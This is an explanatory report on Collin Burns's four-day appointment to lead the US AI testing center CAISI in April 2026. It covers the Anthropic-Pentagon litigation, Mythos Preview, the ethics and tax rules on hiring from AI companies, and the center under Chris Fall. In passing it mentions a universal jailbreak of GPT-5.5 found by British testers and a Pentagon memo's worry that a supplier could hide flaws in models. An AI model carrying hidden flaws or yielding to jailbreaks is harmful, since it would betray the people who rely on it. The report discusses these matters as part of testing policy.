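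In practice the designation was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from Pentagon work, both as a direct supplier and as a subcontractor, but companies with military contracts could still use Claude for their other customers. A government lawyer agreed that, under section 3252, a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. The same lawyer conceded that Hegseth's wider ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and said he did not know why Hegseth had announced it.

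In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also told customers on 5 March that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, and apologized for the tone of an internal post about the dispute that had been leaked to the press. More than a hundred companies still contacted Anthropic with worries about the consequences, and it told the court that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars were on hold. The Pentagon agreement itself was a small loss for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $14 billion a year in February (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026).

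### Two lawsuits

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. It challenged Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation in a federal district court in California, and the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

The government's main evidence was a memo by Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense who was the Pentagon's top research and technology official and had negotiated with Anthropic. In late February, Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex" on social media, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. In the memo, he argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that a hostile supplier could hide flaws in them. He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law's, sought a role in approving operations,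 and attacked the Pentagon in the press. He also cited a time when Anthropic's leadership questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

The judge in California, Rita Lin, a Biden appointee according to Breaking Defense (2026), found little support for this. Anthropic testified that it could not reach or change a model once the model was running on the military's secure networks, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael explained that an approval role meant the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for an exception to either limit. That is much less than a say in operations generally, though a commander might reasonably dislike asking a supplier for permission. The complaint about active operations rested only on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another contractor.

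On 26 March Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. She concluded that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The government's lawyers argued that the real cause was Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms. Lin replied that the same limits had applied since the military began using Claude Gov, and that officials had turned against the company only after it made the dispute public. She gave little weight to the Pentagon's change of policy in January, which could explain why it no longer accepted those limits. But a contract dispute would explain only why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, not why Trump's order also covered, in Lin's example, the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design a website.

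Lin's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), issued in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other suppliers by lawful means. The injunction took effect on 2 April, according to the law firm Jones Walker, and the government appealed.

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation. They did not decide whether it was legal and called the questions "novel and difficult". They considered the financial harm to one company less serious than the harm of a court managing the military's choice of AI during an active conflict. They also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal to allow the two uses, whereas Lin had attributed it to the company's public criticism. The judges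 set a hearing for 19 May and told both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

The two decisions left the government's measures in different positions on 20 April:

| Measure | What it covered | Position on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by every federal agency | Blocked |
| Hegseth's announcement on X | Commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors | Blocked |
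| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Blocked |
| Section 4713 designation | Sales to the Pentagon, directly or as a subcontractor | In force |

In the final rulings, in August and September 2026, Lin struck down the section 3252 designation and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under section 4713.

### Mythos Preview

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit's order, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that parts of the government badly wanted. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

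Because attackers could do great harm with such a model, Anthropic kept it from the general public. It gave access to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Press reports usually put the total at about 40, while Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) later counted roughly 50.

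Politico reported on 14 April that CAISI was testing the model's hacking ability, and that staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings. Rajan (2026) summarized the story for Reuters in *Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, but Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Politico described agencies as sidestepping Trump's ban, although Lin's injunction was already in effect and Axios understood that Anthropic could do business with any part of the government except the Pentagon.

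The same day, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget, emailed Cabinet departments about Mythos. Bloomberg took the email to mean that the government was preparing to give major agencies a version of the model. *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports that the office denied that it was giving anyone access. The denial does not contradict the email, in which Barbaccia wrote only of the safeguards needed "before potentially releasing a modified version".

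Civilian departments had practical reasons to want Mythos. The Energy Department, which helps protect the electric grid, and the Treasury, which helps protect the financial system, could use it to find weaknesses before an attacker did. Anthropic's two limits hardly affected such work. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic, and that talks were progressing with the White House but not with the Pentagon. A second official said the government should evaluate every leading model but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", much as Sacks had in October.

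On Friday 17 April, Amodei met Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, at the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The White House called the meeting introductory and described it as "productive and constructive", Gold and Treene reported in *CEO of blacklisted Anthropic and White House hold ‘productive’ discussions on AI*. Anthropic also called it productive. Neither side announced an agreement. Anthropic had recently hired Ballard, a lobbying firm where Wiles had worked for years, to help with Pentagon procurement. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026).

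On Sunday 19 April, the day before Burns started, Axios reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Mythos Preview. Axios cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said that other parts of the department were using the model too. Reuters, in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026), could not immediately verify this. If it was true, the military was using a new Anthropic model while its lawyers were arguing that the company's products endangered national security. Anthropic's opening brief in the D.C. Circuit was due that Wednesday, 22 April. The White House had kept its own talks with the company open, and Axios' sources expected the next discussions to cover how departments other than the Pentagon might use Mythos.

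## Burns's appointment and removal, 20 to 23 April 2026

Almost everything known about Burns's days at CAISI comes from two news articles. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, the White House correspondent of the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the first on Thursday 23 April 2026, and Ian Duncan of the Washington Post published the second the next day. Both reported that Commerce had picked Burns and then dropped him, but only Duncan gave a reason. They differed on whether Burns had started the job.

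### How Commerce chose him

The Commerce Department selected Burns, but reporters did not say who recruited him, when, or who approved the choice. Mitchell cited unnamed "sources familiar with the matter" and named no official who had backed Burns.

NIST had named no director when it briefed its advisory committee on 27 March, so Commerce either had not settled on Burns by then or was not ready to announce him. That left a fairly short time for any consultation with the White House before 20 April.

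It is also unclear who made the decision. Arvind Raman, the current director of NIST, did not take office until 30 June, according to Axios. In April the decision probably rested with acting officials at NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's office, or both.

According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House "realized" that Burns had worked at Anthropic. Commerce must already have known, since Anthropic was his most recent employer.

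The White House may have missed this about the incoming head of the government's AI testing office because nobody there had the job of noticing. David Sacks had stepped down as AI adviser in March, and the White House had still not replaced him in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. Sacks, a critic of Anthropic, would be unlikely to have overlooked the name of Burns's employer. No account makes this connection, but the vacancy makes a failure of communication easier to believe.

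### Monday to Thursday

According to the Post, Burns started on Monday 20 April. This was the first working day after Dario Amodei met Susie Wiles at the White House, though nobody has reported a link between the two.

The coverage does not describe anything Burns did at the center that week. CAISI was reportedly testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, so as director he would have been responsible for evaluating his former employer's model. It is not known whether he took part in the testing or had agreed to stay out of it.

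On Thursday afternoon, according to the Post, Burns was asked to resign. Mitchell's article, dated the same day, includes the Commerce spokesman's statement announcing Chris Fall as the next director. Burns's tenure is commonly described as four days, which counts both Monday and Thursday.

On 27 April, Nimitz Tech's technology policy newsletter, *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026), described Burns's removal, so some machine-written summaries are wrong to put his appointment in May.

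### The Daily Signal's correction

Mitchell's article changed after she published it. A note at the end reads, "The story previously said that Burns would leave CAISI." The earlier wording implied that Burns had already joined CAISI, which agreed with the Post's report the next day.

According to the corrected version, Commerce chose Fall while Burns was still "in the onboarding process", the paperwork and checks a new federal employee goes through to enter a post. The headline says the administration changed an earlier plan to "tap" Burns, and the text says his hiring "would have been significant", as if it had never happened.

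The note does not give a reason for the correction. Mitchell may have learned more about Burns's status, or Commerce may have objected to the first version. The article indirectly quotes an unnamed Commerce official as thanking Burns for his "willingness to serve", a phrase that suits a candidate better than someone who had held the job since Monday. The corrected version may be true, but Commerce also had some reason to prefer it, because withdrawing an offer is less embarrassing than removing a director on his fourth day. Mitchell still used that version in July, when she wrote that the administration had "initially picked" Burns and that Commerce selected Fall during the onboarding.

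### Whether he had taken office

The two accounts disagree over whether Burns was the director that week or only about to become director, but they do not necessarily conflict on when he started work. New employees often begin before all their paperwork and security checks are complete, so Burns could have started on Monday and still have been in onboarding on Thursday. Mitchell does not give a start date or deny the one in the Post.

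Later coverage mostly describes Burns as having started the job. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, wrote in July that he "left less than a week after taking office". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* called him the center's previous director and Fall its third testing chief to leave in about a year. Besides Burns and Fall, that count presumably includes Elizabeth Kelly, who had left almost a year and a half earlier.

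Few of these articles show any sign of fresh reporting on Burns, so their number adds little to the Post's account. A possible exception is the Associated Press, which wrote in a November story carried by ABC News that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days". It had spoken to two former government officials, but cited them on the center's new reporting line to the White House, not the firing.

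Burns probably started work on Monday. The Post gave specific days, and Mitchell's own first version assumed that he was at CAISI. His formal status is less certain. The date of his oath of office, or of a signed appointment, would settle it, but the coverage mentions neither.

### Resignation or dismissal

Sources differ more in how they describe Burns's departure than on the facts. In the Fortune article *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) wrote that Burns "was dismissed from his position after just days on the job". The Associated Press used the word "fired". MeriTalk, reporting Fall's departure in July, called Fall the second CAISI director "to resign" in three months, which implies that Burns also resigned.

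All of these are compatible with the Post's account that Burns was asked to resign, since an employee who resigns because his superiors tell him to has still lost his job against his will. The web address of the Post's own article contains the word "fires". The coverage does not establish whether Burns submitted a resignation or refused and was dismissed. The difference would matter to his personnel record but has little bearing on why the government no longer wanted him.

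Mitchell's corrected account differs in substance. If Burns never formally became director, he had no post to resign from, and Commerce withdrew its choice. He would still have lost the job because of someone else's decision.

The articles also disagree about whose decision it was. Mitchell writes that the Commerce Department changed its mind, while the Post reports that the White House intervened. Both could be right if the White House objected and Commerce carried out the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a similar division of roles in June, when Commerce formally restricted access to two Anthropic models after a struggle among people close to the president. That is weak evidence about April, but it shows that a decision issued by Commerce can originate elsewhere.

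### When Commerce chose Fall

MeriTalk's first article on Fall seems to contradict Mitchell about when Fall was selected. MeriTalk reported that Fall got the job a week after the Post's article, which would be around 1 May. Goldman placed the selection at the end of April.

The Commerce Department's statement largely resolves this. A spokesperson gave MeriTalk a sentence praising the "scientific leadership" that Fall would bring, and the same sentence appears word for word in Mitchell's article of 23 April. Commerce was evidently reusing an earlier statement. MeriTalk's new information was an email from NIST confirming Fall's role, and it probably mistook the date of that confirmation for the date Fall was chosen.

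It is harder to establish whether Commerce settled on Fall before or after telling Burns to go. Mitchell's wording implies that it chose Fall first, while Burns's onboarding was still under way. The timing in the Post's account also suggests this. If Burns received the request on Thursday afternoon, Commerce had a successor and a prepared quotation about him by the end of the day. Someone had presumably got Fall's agreement before then, so Commerce probably decided against Burns at least a little before telling him.

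The April statement called Fall the next director and did not mention an acting or interim role. In July, however, a Commerce official told Axios that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary". If so, Commerce may have needed only someone with government experience who was available at once, which would have been quicker to arrange than a permanent director. But the official was speaking on the day the department confirmed Fall's resignation, when it was convenient to present his departure as planned.

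### The reported reasons

The Commerce Department spokesman's on-the-record statement to Mitchell explained the choice of Fall but did not mention Burns. The department's only reported comment about Burns came from the unnamed official, who thanked him and told Mitchell that Commerce had "decided to move in a different direction".

This describes the decision without explaining it. The official's courtesy is only slight evidence that Burns had done nothing wrong during his four days, because officials often thank people they have just removed. The official did not complain about his conduct or qualifications, and neither did anyone else in the later coverage.

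According to the Post, the White House objected once it found out about Burns's work at Anthropic. No named official has confirmed this, but it is still the most plausible explanation for his removal, partly because it accounts for the speed. Commerce knew about Burns's career before it chose him, so his career alone cannot explain why the government accepted him on Monday and rejected him on Thursday. The White House learning about his employer between those days would explain the change.

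If the White House had not looked at Burns before, however, everything else about him was new to it too, including his apparent lack of management experience. It could have objected to both his employer and his inexperience, or Commerce could have preferred Fall for reasons it never gave.

The government's court fight with Anthropic makes the Post's explanation more believable but doesn't prove it. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but nobody has reported an objection to that, which suggests that any problem was with Anthropic rather than with AI companies in general.

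Anthropic's hiring had also caused some resentment earlier. Goldman reported that Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, had joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments" after leaving the government. She was one of several former Biden officials the company hired, and Goldman thought these hires may have contributed to its bad relations with Trump's technology advisers. An official who already associated Anthropic with the Biden administration might well have been unhappy to see one of its researchers running CAISI.

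However, the White House was not uniformly hostile to Anthropic that month. It had called the meeting with Amodei productive, and by early May Trump had told CNBC that the company was "shaping up". But it could have wanted Anthropic's models without wanting a former Anthropic researcher in charge of testing them.

The accounts of the removal also leave unclear what the objection to Anthropic was. "Ties" could mean Burns's past employment there, shares he might still have held, or a suspicion that he shared the company's views on regulation. He might have been able to resolve a financial conflict by selling any shares, but he could not change where he had worked.

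Another complaint was about procedure. According to the Post, senior White House figures had not been briefed on the appointment beforehand. Goldman instead describes unnamed administration officials "telling reporters that they had not been informed", so in her version the people complaining are the ones who had been left out. They would know firsthand whether they had been told, but they would also have a motive to distance themselves from an appointment that had gone wrong.

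Nimitz Tech went further and attributed the removal partly to "a lack of internal vetting", without citing a source. Vetting means checking a candidate's background, which Commerce could have done thoroughly without telling the White House. The newsletter probably confused Commerce's failure to consult the White House with a failure to vet Burns.

The procedural complaint probably does not fully explain the removal, since officials who had no objection to Burns could have complained to Commerce about the lack of notice and let him stay. The two reported reasons explain it better together than either does alone: Commerce did not consult the White House, and the White House then learned something about Burns that it disliked.

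### How later accounts repeated the motive

Over the following months, some accounts repeated the Anthropic explanation as fact, though it came from a newspaper's report. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, more cautiously described it in a letter to Lutnick as something "many believe". The table shows how each account explained the removal and what support it offered.

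| Account | Date in 2026 | Reason given for the removal | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | 23 April | Commerce chose a "different direction" | Unnamed Commerce official |
| Washington Post | 24 April | Burns's work at Anthropic, which the White House discovered late | Unnamed sources |
| Nimitz Tech | 27 April | Anthropic ties and poor vetting | None |
| Goldman | 6 May | None stated directly, but officials said they had not been told | Unnamed officials |
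| Transformer | July | "In part", antipathy toward Anthropic | An attribution to nobody in particular |
| PYMNTS | July | Ties to Anthropic | A report in The Hill |
| Straight Arrow News | July | Ties to Anthropic | None |
| NDTV | July | His past work at Anthropic | "Reports at the time" |
| Khanna | 13 August | Hostility toward Anthropic, as "many believe" | The Post and PCMag |

Most of these accounts probably come from the Post, directly or through one another. Transformer had two sources of its own who knew about CAISI, but it cited them on the center's current role, not on Burns. The Hill may have had separate information in July, though PYMNTS's summary of its report gives no sign of any. The claim that Burns lost the job because of Anthropic effectively still rests on one newspaper's anonymous sources. Mitchell's article is independent evidence that Commerce replaced him, but she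 mentioned Anthropic only to explain why his hiring would have been significant.

### Statements from those involved

Neither Mitchell's article nor any of the later accounts includes a comment from Burns, Anthropic or the White House about the removal. Burns's silence is compatible with any of the explanations. He may have wanted to avoid a public argument with the government, or he may have known little more about the decision than the reporters did.

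In his letter, sent nearly four months after the removal, Khanna asked the Commerce Department for its "specific justifications" and set a deadline of 1 September 2026. The letter is not good evidence about the motive, because Khanna was relying on press reports and belonged to the opposition party. It also described Fall as having resigned on one page and as ousted by the White House on the next. But the request shows that Commerce's April explanation had not satisfied at least one senior member of Congress. In November, the White House answered specific questions from the Associated Press about the center with a general statement about Trump's AI policy.

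## Hiring from AI companies: reactions and conflict-of-interest rules

About a week after the removal, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, called Burns "an excellent technocratic pick" in *AI 166 Google Sells Out* (2026). He thought Chris Fall had no deep technical understanding of AI. He did not consider Fall a terrible choice, but he called the switch from Burns to Fall "a massive missed opportunity".

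The newsletter also quotes Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025 and helped write its AI Action Plan. Ball wrote that Burns was "well regarded by everyone I knew in his field" and found it strange that the government had dropped him. He also said Burns had given up Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job.

Ball's statement about the shares is the only public evidence on Burns's finances, and neither Burns nor Anthropic has confirmed it. "Giving up" shares could mean selling them, or losing shares that Burns would have received only if he had stayed. The amount is also unknown. A senior official's public financial disclosure would normally help settle this, but new officials have 30 days to file one, and Burns held the job for only four.

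Ball and Mowshowitz already disagreed with the administration about Anthropic. Ball had urged the White House to withdraw the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation and called the dispute a "stupid, manufactured crisis", but he had also worked for this administration, so his criticism is hard to dismiss as partisan. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic in the same newsletter for racing to build superintelligence, so he was not simply taking its side.

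No named person defended the removal in the published coverage. The closest thing to a defense was the Commerce Department's praise of Fall in its statement to Mitchell. MeriTalk reported that Fall had been assistant director for defense programs at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the administration could reasonably have preferred him for his government experience. It was also in court against Anthropic, which gave it an understandable reason not to want a recent Anthropic employee testing the company's models.

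Some conservatives had objected to this kind of hiring before. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes a pattern of people with links to the technology industry entering government and pursuing policies the industry wants, and mentions Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, in connection with criticism of it in 2024. Its example is Ben Buchanan, a Biden adviser who helped restrict exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions. Their agreement doesn't show that Anthropic influenced Buchanan, but an official without links to the industry would not have raised the suspicion.

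No published report attributes Burns's removal to a violation of ethics rules. The rules still matter to the argument over his hiring because the government usually relies on them to manage the conflicts of interest created by hiring from an AI company.

### What the ethics rules require

Federal law has separate rules for an official's financial interests and past employment. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for executive branch employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their own financial interests. The ban also covers the financial interests of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A "particular matter" can be a contract or investigation involving one company, or a decision focused on a small, identifiable group, such as the developers of frontier models. Broad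 policy that affects many different interests does not count.

Prosecutors do not have to prove that the employee acted unfairly or made any money. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a willful violation.

Under the government's regulations, the effect on the employee's finances must be direct and predictable, which requires a close causal link and a real, not speculative, chance that the effect will occur. The size of the effect does not matter. It is less clear how this test applies to CAISI than to a regulator, because the center cannot block a model's release. But the White House was already trying to influence who could use the most powerful models. It opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organizations, partly for security reasons, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *AI 166 Google Sells Out*. If officials relied on the center's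 tests in such decisions, a company could lose customers because of a bad result. A director who owned shares in that company would be wise to assume that section 208 applied.

An employee can comply by selling the shares (divestiture) or by keeping them and staying out of the matter (recusal). The official who made the appointment can also grant a written waiver in advance, after full disclosure, if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the employee's work. Regulations also exempt small holdings of publicly traded stock, but Anthropic was still private in April 2026.

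Past employment falls under a separate rule on impartiality, section 2635.502 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It applies for one year after someone leaves an employer, whether or not they still own shares. Federal employees should stay out of any matter in which that employer is a party if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. Breaking the rule can lead to discipline but is not in itself a crime.

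The agency can authorize the employee to take part anyway if the government's need for that person outweighs the likely damage to public confidence. It considers how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion the employee would have, and how difficult it would be to give the work to someone else. This authorization does not permit anything that section 208 forbids.

Burns had worked at Anthropic since December 2024, so the one-year rule would probably have barred him from tests of its models, including Mythos Preview, until about April 2027, unless Commerce authorized him to take part. He had left OpenAI more than a year before, so the rule no longer covered OpenAI, though section 208 would still have applied to any OpenAI shares he owned. Fall's last employer, MITRE, could create a conflict under the one-year rule, but MITRE does not sell frontier models, so this would rarely interfere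 with the center's main work.

Section 2635.503 generally sets a longer bar of two years on working on a former employer's matters if the employer gave the person more than $10,000 outside its normal pay and benefits while knowing they were being considered for a government job. An AI company could trigger this by letting a departing researcher keep shares they would normally forfeit. President Biden also required his political appointees to sign a pledge to stay out of their former employers' matters for two years, but Trump revoked that requirement on 20 January 2025.

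### Tax relief for officials who sell

Selling shares that have risen in value normally means paying tax on the gain immediately. Section 1043 of the tax code lets an official postpone that tax when ethics rules make the sale necessary. The official must first get a certificate of divestiture, which the Office of Government Ethics issues in the executive branch. The official must then put the money into US government bonds or approved diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. The tax comes due when the official sells the new investments.

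This relief is available to federal officers and employees and their immediate families. Someone who sells before taking office cannot get it, because they are not yet a federal employee and certificates do not cover past sales. A new official who wants the relief therefore has to start work still owning the shares, stay out of matters that affect them, and sell once the certificate arrives.

If Burns sold Anthropic shares before Monday 20 April, he would have owed any tax immediately. If he sold them that week, his eligibility to defer the tax would have depended on whether he was legally a federal employee yet, which is unclear from accounts of his onboarding. Any shares he lost by leaving Anthropic early would have produced no gain to tax.

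### An invented example

In an imaginary case, a researcher leaves an AI company on 31 May and becomes the center's director on 1 June. She owns shares in the company worth $2 million, which she bought for $200,000. The center is due to test the company's new model in July.

While she owns the shares, she cannot approve the test plan, advise the testers or decide how to present the results. If a bad result lowered the company's value by 5%, she would lose $100,000. She would break the law by taking part even if the result was good and she had been fair.

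If she had sold the shares in May, she would have gained $1.8 million and owed $428,400 in federal tax at 23.8%, the top rate on long-term investment gains. If she waits until June, gets a certificate and puts the full $2 million into government bonds, she owes nothing for now. If she reinvests only $1.5 million, she owes $119,000 in tax on the other $500,000.

The company is private, so she may also have trouble finding a buyer or need the company's permission to sell. Until the sale is complete, she has to stay out of the July test and possibly much else:

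| Task | While she owns the shares | After selling, until 31 May of the next year | After that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing her former company's model | Forbidden without a waiver | Needs authorization if her impartiality is in question | Generally allowed |
| Testing a competitor's model | Forbidden if it would directly and predictably affect her shares | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
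| Setting test standards for all frontier developers | Probably forbidden without a waiver | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |

Selling the shares therefore lets her do most of her job, but she still cannot freely supervise the July test. She may also have friends at the company, share its opinions about AI, or hope to work there again. Section 208 would require her to stay out of matters affecting the company if she began negotiating for a job there, but not if she only privately hoped to return.

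### The case for hiring from AI companies

The argument for choosing someone like Burns has three premises:

1. The center needs to find out what frontier models can do and how their safeguards fail.
2. The people best able to do this have built or attacked such models themselves.
3. Most of those people work, or recently worked, at a few companies.

It follows that the center should recruit from those companies or accept weaker testing.

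There is good evidence that skilled testers matter. Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A less capable team might have missed it and concluded that the safeguards were sound. The British institute also recruited from industry; its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

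Only part of this expertise is concentrated in companies. Burns helped create MMLU and MATH and developed his method for finding latent knowledge before he joined OpenAI. Universities and nonprofit testing groups also train capable people. But experience with the largest unreleased models is much harder to get outside a company. Burns's weak-to-strong experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and few academics could have run them.

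The argument is also stronger for the center's technical staff than for its director. Elizabeth Kelly, for instance, had left the technical work to others. A director without technical training can run the office well with a good deputy, but will find it harder to tell whether a reassuring test result means that the model is safe or that the testers did not try hard enough. The center probably needs a senior official with this expertise, though not necessarily the director.

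Money makes people at AI companies hard to recruit. Transformer reported that some secondary markets, where investors trade shares in private companies, valued Anthropic at as much as $1 trillion that April, so a researcher there might have to give up a fortune to take a government salary. If Ball was right about what Burns gave up, the next candidate has good reason to ask for assurances from the White House as well as Commerce before selling anything or moving.

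### The case for an independent tester

The argument against such a hire starts from the purpose of testing:

1. A government test is useful only if people outside the tested company can trust the result.
2. Someone with financial, professional or personal ties to a company may favor it, perhaps without realizing it.
3. Outsiders often cannot check for such bias, because the center and the companies share results in confidence.

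On this view, the people in charge of testing should be independent of the companies they test.

The concern is realistic because companies already have a lot of control. In the GPT-5.5 case, OpenAI told the public it had dealt with the jailbreak, but the British institute could not properly test the final version. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, objected to a private company "grading its own homework" and wanted someone other than the developers to decide whether a model was safe to release. He was not writing about Burns, but a testing office full of recent employees of those developers could look like a similar problem.

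It is less certain how far past employment distorts a tester's judgment. Two months before his appointment, Burns had co-written a paper that exposed flaws in models from Anthropic and its competitors. That is some evidence that he could criticize his employer, although he did so with its cooperation and in a research paper rather than a government finding that might hurt its business. Bias could also work against competitors, whose models CAISI tests too. A director who was too hard on OpenAI could help Anthropic without being involved in any test of Anthropic's models.

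Even a director who has never worked in the industry has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because they give CAISI access voluntarily. Hiring rules cannot fix this. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would address part of this problem by requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors licensed by CAISI. The bill would also give the center a budget of $100 million a year. Mandatory audits would make testing depend less on the companies' goodwill, but the auditors would need the same scarce experts, and the center would need enough expertise of its own to judge the auditors.

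### Whether recusal is enough

Recusal works well for an ordinary employee. If one of the center's testers had just come from Anthropic, a colleague could test Anthropic's models while the new tester tested other companies'.

Recusal works less well for a director. Anthropic was one of only a few frontier developers, and Mythos Preview was probably the most important model the center had to test that spring. Burns could have handed the test to a deputy, but the deputy would still have depended on him for staff, money and promotion. Commerce could have made the separation convincing by having the deputy report directly to the head of NIST on matters involving Anthropic.

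Some of a director's most important decisions, such as which dangers to test for and how much risk is too much, affect every company. After selling any shares, Burns could generally have made those decisions under the one-year rule, because they do not involve Anthropic as a specific party. This is sensible, since a director who had to avoid them would have little left to do. But recusal would not have satisfied someone whose main worry was that Burns shared Anthropic's views on AI risk.

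Officials had faced that kind of objection before. The reported opposition to Paul Christiano in 2024 was about his beliefs, and VentureBeat had written of a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI safety circles, including at Anthropic. Ethics law deals with interests and relationships and does not disqualify people for their opinions. An administration may still prefer a director who shares its views, but that is a political choice that does little to make the tester more independent.

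Independence from the government matters as well. In April 2026, the administration was fighting Anthropic in court while one of its offices tested the company's models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A director with no ties to any AI company could still face pressure to find fault with a company the White House disliked, or to be lenient with one it favored.

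Divestiture, a year's recusal from tests of Anthropic's models and a separate chain of command for those tests would have dealt with Burns's most serious conflicts of interest. These measures would have made him less useful to the center that year, and Commerce could reasonably have decided that it needed a director without such limits. That would have been a good reason to choose someone else before 20 April, but it is a weaker reason for removing him on his fourth day, since Commerce already knew where he had worked.

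## The center after Burns, from Chris Fall to December 2026

Chris Fall had the government experience that Burns lacked, and nobody has reported a White House objection to him. He still left after three months, and in November 2026 the center had no permanent director. Some of the center's troubles in those months would probably have happened under any director, so the effect of Burns's removal is hard to isolate.

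### Fall compared with Burns

Fall had spent much of his career managing research for the government. In the latter half of Trump's first term, he ran the Energy Department's Office of Science, which oversees ten national laboratories. He had also led national security and international affairs at the White House science office and was vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, MeriTalk reported.

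Published accounts of Fall's career don't suggest that he could design an AI evaluation, as Burns could, so he probably relied on the center's staff to judge the tests. But unlike Burns, he already knew some of the agencies the center had to work with.

Fall could also deal with Anthropic from his first day, whereas the one-year impartiality rule would have restricted Burns. This mattered in June, when the center's most urgent work was on Anthropic's models.

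### New agreements in May

On 1 May, eight days after Commerce announced Fall's appointment, the center published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The staff probably deserve more of the credit than Fall, who had just started.

Four days later the center announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic therefore remained a testing partner less than two weeks after the government reportedly removed a director for having worked there.

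Zvi Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* reproduces the announcement in full. In it, the center said it had done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, though most of the 40 must have been done before Fall took over. The lawyer Jessica Tillipman, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that companies had accepted testing before and after release, testing in classified settings, and testing of models with safeguards reduced or removed. She doubted that a company with no interest in federal contracts would agree to all that. Mowshowitz thought the companies were happy to accept, because the tests would barely slow them down and would help them avoid stricter rules.

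Mowshowitz used a copy of the announcement because the government had taken the original offline. Commerce never explained why, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. Cat Zakrzewski, a Washington Post reporter whom Mowshowitz quotes, attributed the deletion to sensitivities in the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, during a "turf war" over who should evaluate AI models.

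That office, headed by Sean Cairncross, had responded to Mythos Preview by proposing a large new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials opposed the plan, and one person described the dispute to the Post as a "knife fight". David Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, accused the plan's supporters of using a crisis to build a permanent bureaucracy.

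Fall had no known connection to Anthropic, but within two weeks of his selection he was caught up in a quarrel with part of the White House. Some of the friction between the White House and Commerce over the center was clearly about who controlled testing rather than about Burns.

### The executive order and the pause in publishing

On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that decided part of this dispute against Commerce. It asked companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The order divided responsibility for testing among several national security organizations instead of giving the center the main role, according to *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

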